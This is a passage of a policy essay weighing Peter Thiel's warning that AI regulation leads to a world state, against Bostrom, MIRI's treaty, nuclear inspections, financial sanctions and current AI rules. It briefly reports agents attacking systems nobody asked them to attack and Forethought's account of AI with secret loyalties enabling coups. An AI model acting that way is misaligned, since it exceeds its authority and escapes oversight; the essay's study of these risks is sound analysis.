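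Thiel's description fits parts of this. The ban would need to cover the whole world, it would end a line of scientific research, and Yudkowsky would accept force against countries that refused to join. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's messages, but stopping people from working on an idea is much harder without watching them. The drafters also admit that better methods could weaken the agreement. If researchers learned to train a dangerous system on less hardware, the limits would have to come down, and monitors would have to inspect smaller places.

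Other parts of his description don't fit the draft. It is a treaty between governments that would continue to exist, though critics may doubt that the powers it creates would stay within its limits. A limit of 16 expensive chips would affect a university laboratory and many small companies, but it is far from the surveillance of "every keystroke" that Thiel described at the Hoover Institution.

Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, so it is false to say that he wants to "stop all science". He has argued for using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, partly so that somebody might then solve the alignment problem. Thiel usually complains that society has lost this sort of ambition. The phrase is also wrong for Thunberg, whose best-known demand is that governments listen to scientists. In 2022 she said that Germany would be making a mistake if it closed working nuclear plants and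 turned to coal.

### What Bostrom wrote

Thiel had picked out Bostrom as an opponent well before the San Francisco lectures. In the 2022 talk he said that academics like Bostrom were "cogs in the machine" with nothing to say for themselves, and compared them to the mouth of Sauron, the dark lord's herald in *The Lord of the Rings*. He found them useful as a sign of where the spirit of the age was heading. He then read aloud four steps from Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) and called them a programme.

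In that paper Bostrom pictures inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists couldn't have known that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks some people would have done it, and cities would not have lasted long.

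His hypothesis is that if invention continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and almost any goal, including mass destruction, will appeal to a few of the billions of people alive.

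The four steps that follow from this definition are restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. Bostrom lists them as theoretical possibilities, but Thiel told his audience that "you only need to do these four things", as though Bostrom had prescribed them all together. Bostrom doesn't rate them equally. He has little faith in a general halt to technology and would rather slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. He doesn't expect much from changing people's motives either.

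Thiel has a much better case on policing and governance. Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be preparing an atrocity. This would be more intrusive than monitoring keystrokes. Bostrom writes that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilisation from a wide range of "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, and he considers this a substantial reason to want both measures.

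Bostrom's argument for strong global governance is conditional, and its aim is not to stop science. It is only as strong as his hypothesis is likely, and he doesn't set out to prove the hypothesis. He calls the wearable device a "freedom tag", and says he made the name sound Orwellian to remind readers how a government could misuse it. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology or faction captured a world government. This is very close to Thiel's own fear of a tyranny nobody can undo, but Thiel doesn't mention that Bostrom raises it.

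### The replies

Yudkowsky answered Thiel on theology in a statement to the Washington Post, which Newser reproduces. He said he understood that "authorities from multiple Christian denominations" did not consider Thiel's views on the Antichrist and AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief. Several theologians have rejected Thiel's reading. But the statement doesn't address Thiel's political charge, and a Christian could reject his interpretation of scripture and still worry about who would enforce MIRI's treaty.

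Members of the rationalist community had been arguing about Thiel's criticism since his 2022 talk. One thought he had unknowingly accepted Bostrom's dilemma between dangerous technology and a surveillance state. In this reader's view, Thiel considered the surveillance state worse, but he offered no third option and didn't argue that the technology was less dangerous than Bostrom supposed. Others suspected that he had political motives or was saying what the audience wanted to hear. One doubted that such a major funder of Trump really opposed totalitarianism. A more sympathetic reader suggested that he was objecting to a culture that stifles progress and shapes people's technical conclusions, which could be a fair complaint even if most of those conclusions were right.

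Some of them disliked Bostrom's paper as much as Thiel did. One called the hypothesis impossible to disprove, since it rests on inventions nobody has thought of yet. Another pointed to "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World", an essay in which the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a stronger version of Thiel's case than Thiel has made in public. Tabarrok argues that Bostrom has no mechanism to keep a world state loyal to its mission. Every faction would want to capture it. Its rulers would want better weapons and surveillance to stay in power, so they would have reason to look for black balls while preventing everyone else from developing defenses against them.

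The rationalist who transcribed the Rogan interview was friendlier in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. Thiel had investments in AI companies and every reason to play up the race with China, but he told Rogan that the Communist Party might restrain AI itself because it is so afraid of losing control. (In Aspen two years later he treated Chinese indifference to AI rules as a given.) The author respects him for giving Rogan this argument against the race, and is pleasantly surprised to hear him say that the effective altruists are winning the arguments, because the author hopes to change the world by winning arguments.

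Effective altruists had a similar debate online in 2025, after one of them explained Thiel's reasoning without endorsing it. A commenter who follows his interviews closely found his attacks sloppy and said they targeted the movement's "vibe" and politics, and seldom a technical claim, but thought some of his broader criticisms were valid. Another asked whether Thiel had any strong ethical views, or would mainly pursue money and power when it mattered.

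The effective altruist who had set out Thiel's reasoning asked whether Thiel had anywhere seriously considered that AI might transform the world. Thiel comes closest to an answer in his interview with Ross Douthat, where he said that society has had plenty of smart people and has been stuck for other reasons, such as conformity, so an AI that is merely clever might not change much. This is probably his deepest disagreement with Yudkowsky. If a lack of intelligence isn't what holds the world back, a treaty against superintelligence gives up liberty to prevent something that was never going to happen, but human conformity hardly matters if an AI could out-plan every human institution.

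Thiel also tends to speak as if the people who worry about extinction had never thought about tyranny. One effective altruist objected that the movement has long worked on China partly because it worries about tyranny. Bostrom had already included a repressive global regime in his list of existential risks in 2002. In 2008 he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which the economist Bryan Caplan warned against moves toward world government, because a totalitarian state with no free neighbours would have no rival that could defeat it, and its subjects would have no better society to envy.

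More recently, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group with roots in effective altruism, studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs willing soldiers and officials, but sufficiently capable AI systems could replace them. To prevent this, they want AI companies and governments to adopt rules against systems with secret loyalties and let outsiders check for such loyalties. They share Thiel's fear of a tyranny that nobody can remove, and it leads them to ask for more oversight of AI.

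## Does governing AI risk lead toward a world state?

Thiel's best evidence is that some American agencies already have power well beyond America. He told Ross Douthat that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in effect regulates medicines for the whole world because other countries defer to it, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for nuclear plants. A company can't design a small reactor and build it in Argentina, he said, because nobody would trust the Argentine regulators. No treaty gave either agency this reach. If Thiel is right, much of a world government could develop through countries' habit of deferring to such agencies, without anyone having to vote for it.

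Drug companies do try hard to satisfy the FDA, because the American market is the most profitable, and many smaller regulators save work by relying on its reviews. But those regulators can stop relying on them whenever they like. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine nine days before the FDA did, and Russia and China approved vaccines of their own. Argentina is a poor example for reactors, because in 2014 it began building a small one of its own design under its own regulator, though the project later stalled over money. Russia and China both build reactors abroad without the American commission's approval.

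### Money and sanctions

Thiel has a stronger case on finance. In the leaked San Francisco recordings, as Reason quotes them, he named "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an "Antichrist-like system". In a longer extract in The Nerd Reich, he said it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money", and pointed to the decline of Swiss bank secrecy and to the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments share information about foreigners' bank accounts. He added that banks send their payment instructions through one network, SWIFT, and that an American citizen can't escape American tax anywhere on earth.

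Governments can enforce these rules on people who never agreed to them. Under a 2010 US law, a foreign bank that doesn't report its American customers risks losing 30% of certain payments from the United States. In 2018, after Donald Trump restored sanctions on Iran, the Belgian company SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, although European governments opposed Trump's decision. Fear of catastrophe also helped build the system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, and the public learned of it only in 2006.

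This power belongs mostly to the United States and its allies, and much of it depends on other countries' need for dollars. Thiel himself noted that the United States stays out of the Common Reporting Standard, an exemption that an actual world government would have little reason to give. This power also does not reach every country. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and had SWIFT cut off several large Russian banks, but Russia went on selling oil to India and China.

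The financial evidence therefore fits Thiel's fear of American empire better than his fear of AI regulators. Lonsdale centres his defence of Thiel on the fear of empire, warning that America could turn into a "homogenized world order", as earlier empires did after starting out as defenders of pluralism. He also asks readers to trust Thiel's record, since Thiel backed Facebook and Trump before others saw their importance. That record is a reason to listen to Thiel, but a weak reason to believe this forecast, because a venture investor can be wrong about most companies and still get rich from one, while a single prediction about the end of history has no other bets to make up for it if it is wrong.

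### Powers that outlive the emergency

*Reason* magazine finds the thesis of *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economist Robert Higgs, in Thiel's lectures, though Thiel doesn't credit it to anyone. Higgs studied how the US government grew through two world wars and the Depression. He found that government grows like a ratchet, expanding in a crisis and shrinking afterwards, but not back to the size it would otherwise have had. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do. Higgs argues that this happens mainly because officials and businesses that benefit from the new powers defend them, and because the public comes to regard them as normal.

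Financial surveillance after 2001 fits this pattern well, and an AI disaster could easily repeat it. Emergency powers to inspect data centres might remain long after the emergency.

But Higgs's evidence is about a national government that already had an army and a tax office. A world government would have to take powers away from the officials who, on his theory, fight hardest to keep them. His ratchet therefore makes a heavy-handed national state more likely and may make a world state less likely. During the Covid pandemic, for example, governments closed schools and borders, but the pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 expressly denies the organisation any authority to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States stayed out of that agreement and left the organisation in January 2026.

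Thiel is also less consistent about emergency powers than a follower of Higgs would be. In the leaked recordings, he praised the CIA of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s as "sort of this rogue thing outside the State Department", and said that under anti-communism "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". The CIA was founded at the start of the Cold War and outlasted it, so it is a good example of what Higgs warned about.

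### What fear of the bomb produced

In 1946 the United States proposed something quite close to what Thiel fears. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the United Nations, told the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". His plan drew on an earlier report that J. Robert Oppenheimer had helped write. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and Baruch insisted that no great power could use its veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

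The Soviet Union countered five days later with a proposal that everyone first ban and destroy the weapons and work out the controls afterwards. Stalin's government didn't want foreign inspectors, or an authority in which America's friends would outvote it. The Americans wouldn't give up their bombs in return for a promise. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it never took effect. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

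The Baruch Plan is evidence for Thiel's warning. Frightened people in a powerful democracy proposed an authority above every country and presented it as the alternative to destruction. However, the authority's powers would have covered only atomic energy, and the great powers could not agree even to that.

Governments finally agreed on a much weaker arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons, and promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members gave up the right to make or acquire them and agreed to inspections, but kept the right to civilian nuclear power. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

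The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has, and inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody diverts any to weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden from them, and in 1997 the agency adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. This is a small ratchet of the kind Higgs described. But each country decides whether to sign the additional agreement, and many non-nuclear countries have signed.

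The agency has no army, but it can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the same five powers each have a veto. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and all have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on their own initiative, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

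The treaty still seems to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also held the number down. Most relevant to Thiel's argument, countries have lived with inspections of a dangerous technology for more than fifty years without forming a world state. The arrangement is unfair because five countries exempted themselves, but it leaves power divided among armed rivals rather than giving it to a single ruler.

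AI may be harder to contain this way. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors track chips much as they track uranium, but a thief can copy a finished AI model, and nobody can copy uranium. If inspections failed for that reason, governments might demand more intrusive ones. Nuclear inspectors count large, scarce objects, so their record is much less reassuring about inspections that have to look for files.

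### The AI rules of 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other AI rules now in force to creating an authority above states. It became law in 2024 and applies in all 27 member countries. Companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models there must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or order them to withdraw a model. A national government can't overrule the Commission on this. Companies far from Europe must also follow the law to sell there, and some may find it easier to use one set of practices everywhere. Thiel attributes this kind of influence to the FDA.

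But the EU's members gave it these powers by treaty, and they can leave, as Britain did in 2020. The law exempts military and national-security uses of AI, the uses a tyrant would want most. EU regulation isn't only getting stricter, either, since in November 2025 the Commission itself proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses.

The United States has mostly argued about which level of its own government should make the rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override the states' AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would make AI companies legally responsible for taking care and let the federal government block unsafe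 models. Such bills would move power from the states to the federal government. A classical liberal could reasonably object to this centralisation, but it would strengthen a national government without extending its authority to other countries. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

On 29 September, the day after Thiel's first Nashville lecture, Trump and six companies agreed on something milder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump compared to a constitution and called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The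 Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

There is even less governance of AI between countries. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that their summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the two sides planned a separate dialogue on AI for November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, but neither can make binding rules. These arrangements let governments talk to each other but give nobody authority over them.

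### Amodei's call to slow down

The main proposal to go further has come from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training or technical progress.

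He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

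Anthropic has adopted the first step on its own. The second would create a cartel of sorts, and only the third is global. For that step, Amodei describes negotiations between governments but no body with authority over them. In November, he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it, so the two countries would remain rivals. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so he is unlikely to be trying to gather all power in one place.

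The support of Altman and Musk raises a different worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. If the leading companies agree to limit how fast they develop AI, they could also protect themselves from newcomers. Competition law exists partly to stop such agreements, so governments should demand substantial public scrutiny before making an exception.

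### Power without rules

AI could concentrate power even with very little regulation, although Thiel treats regulation as the road to tyranny. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in their 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, describe three ways a small group might do it. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than their opponents.

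None of this requires a frightened public. If the country where it happened were also far ahead of the others in AI, it might dominate them as well. AI would also reduce the number of people needed to run a world state. Reading every keystroke on earth would once have taken an impossible number of people, but software can now do it.

Amodei, whom Thiel might suspect of wanting too much control, has publicly expressed much the same worry. In January he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

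This danger doesn't justify every rule. A government that responded by putting all advanced AI into one secret national project would give an aspiring dictator what he needed. Davidson and colleagues want outside checks, and they also want several groups to have access to the strongest systems. Their work suggests that it is better to judge an AI rule by whether it leaves more people able to see what the powerful are doing and stop them than by whether it is regulation. By that standard, Amodei's evaluators look better than his speed limit.

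### Palantir and Thiel's own interests

Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist who had stopped technological progress might still be very pleased with what Palantir had already built. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said he didn't think so either, and asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel gave his examples of the FDA and the nuclear regulator, but he never explained what would stop a world state from using Palantir's software.

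Thiel conceded more in the leaked lectures, where he said he had worked on PayPal to build technology that could evade the policies of "the world's powers and principalities", but that "in some ways it got co-opted" and people then had to build new things such as Bitcoin. He said companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted", though they would never be simply in step with Washington. PayPal's history is awkward for his argument, because if a payment company that its founders meant as an escape from governments ended up enforcing their rules, faster innovation may not protect anyone from a world state.

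Palantir never offered much of an escape, since it sells software that lets governments and companies combine and search their data. Its early customers included American intelligence agencies. Michaelson quotes a 2004 article in which Thiel called secret cooperation among the world's intelligence services "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana". Thiel might say that a free country needs such tools to defend itself against worse ones. But he has helped equip the country he thinks is most likely to become the Antichrist.

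Several critics argue that Thiel's whole theory protects his money. Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, writes that Thiel warns against authoritarian systems while profiting from tools that could enable them. Lichtenberg shares the suspicion but allows that the theology may be sincere. His better point is that if people who propose AI rules are legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can argue honestly with them about whether a particular rule is any good.

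Thiel's interests are mixed, though. A company that sells surveillance software to governments could profit greatly from a world state. He also criticises people on his own side. In the leaked lectures he worried that J.D. Vance was "too close to the Pope" and said he hoped for more conflict between them, because he fears any union of church and empire.

Thiel's investments may explain why he finds the argument attractive and why he spends more time on Yudkowsky than on Palantir. But we can't use them to decide whether the argument is true, any more than we can use Anthropic's commercial lead to decide whether Amodei is right about the danger. Argentina's reactor is evidence against Thiel's claim about nuclear regulators, and the suspended Iranian banks are evidence for his claim about finance, regardless of what he owns.
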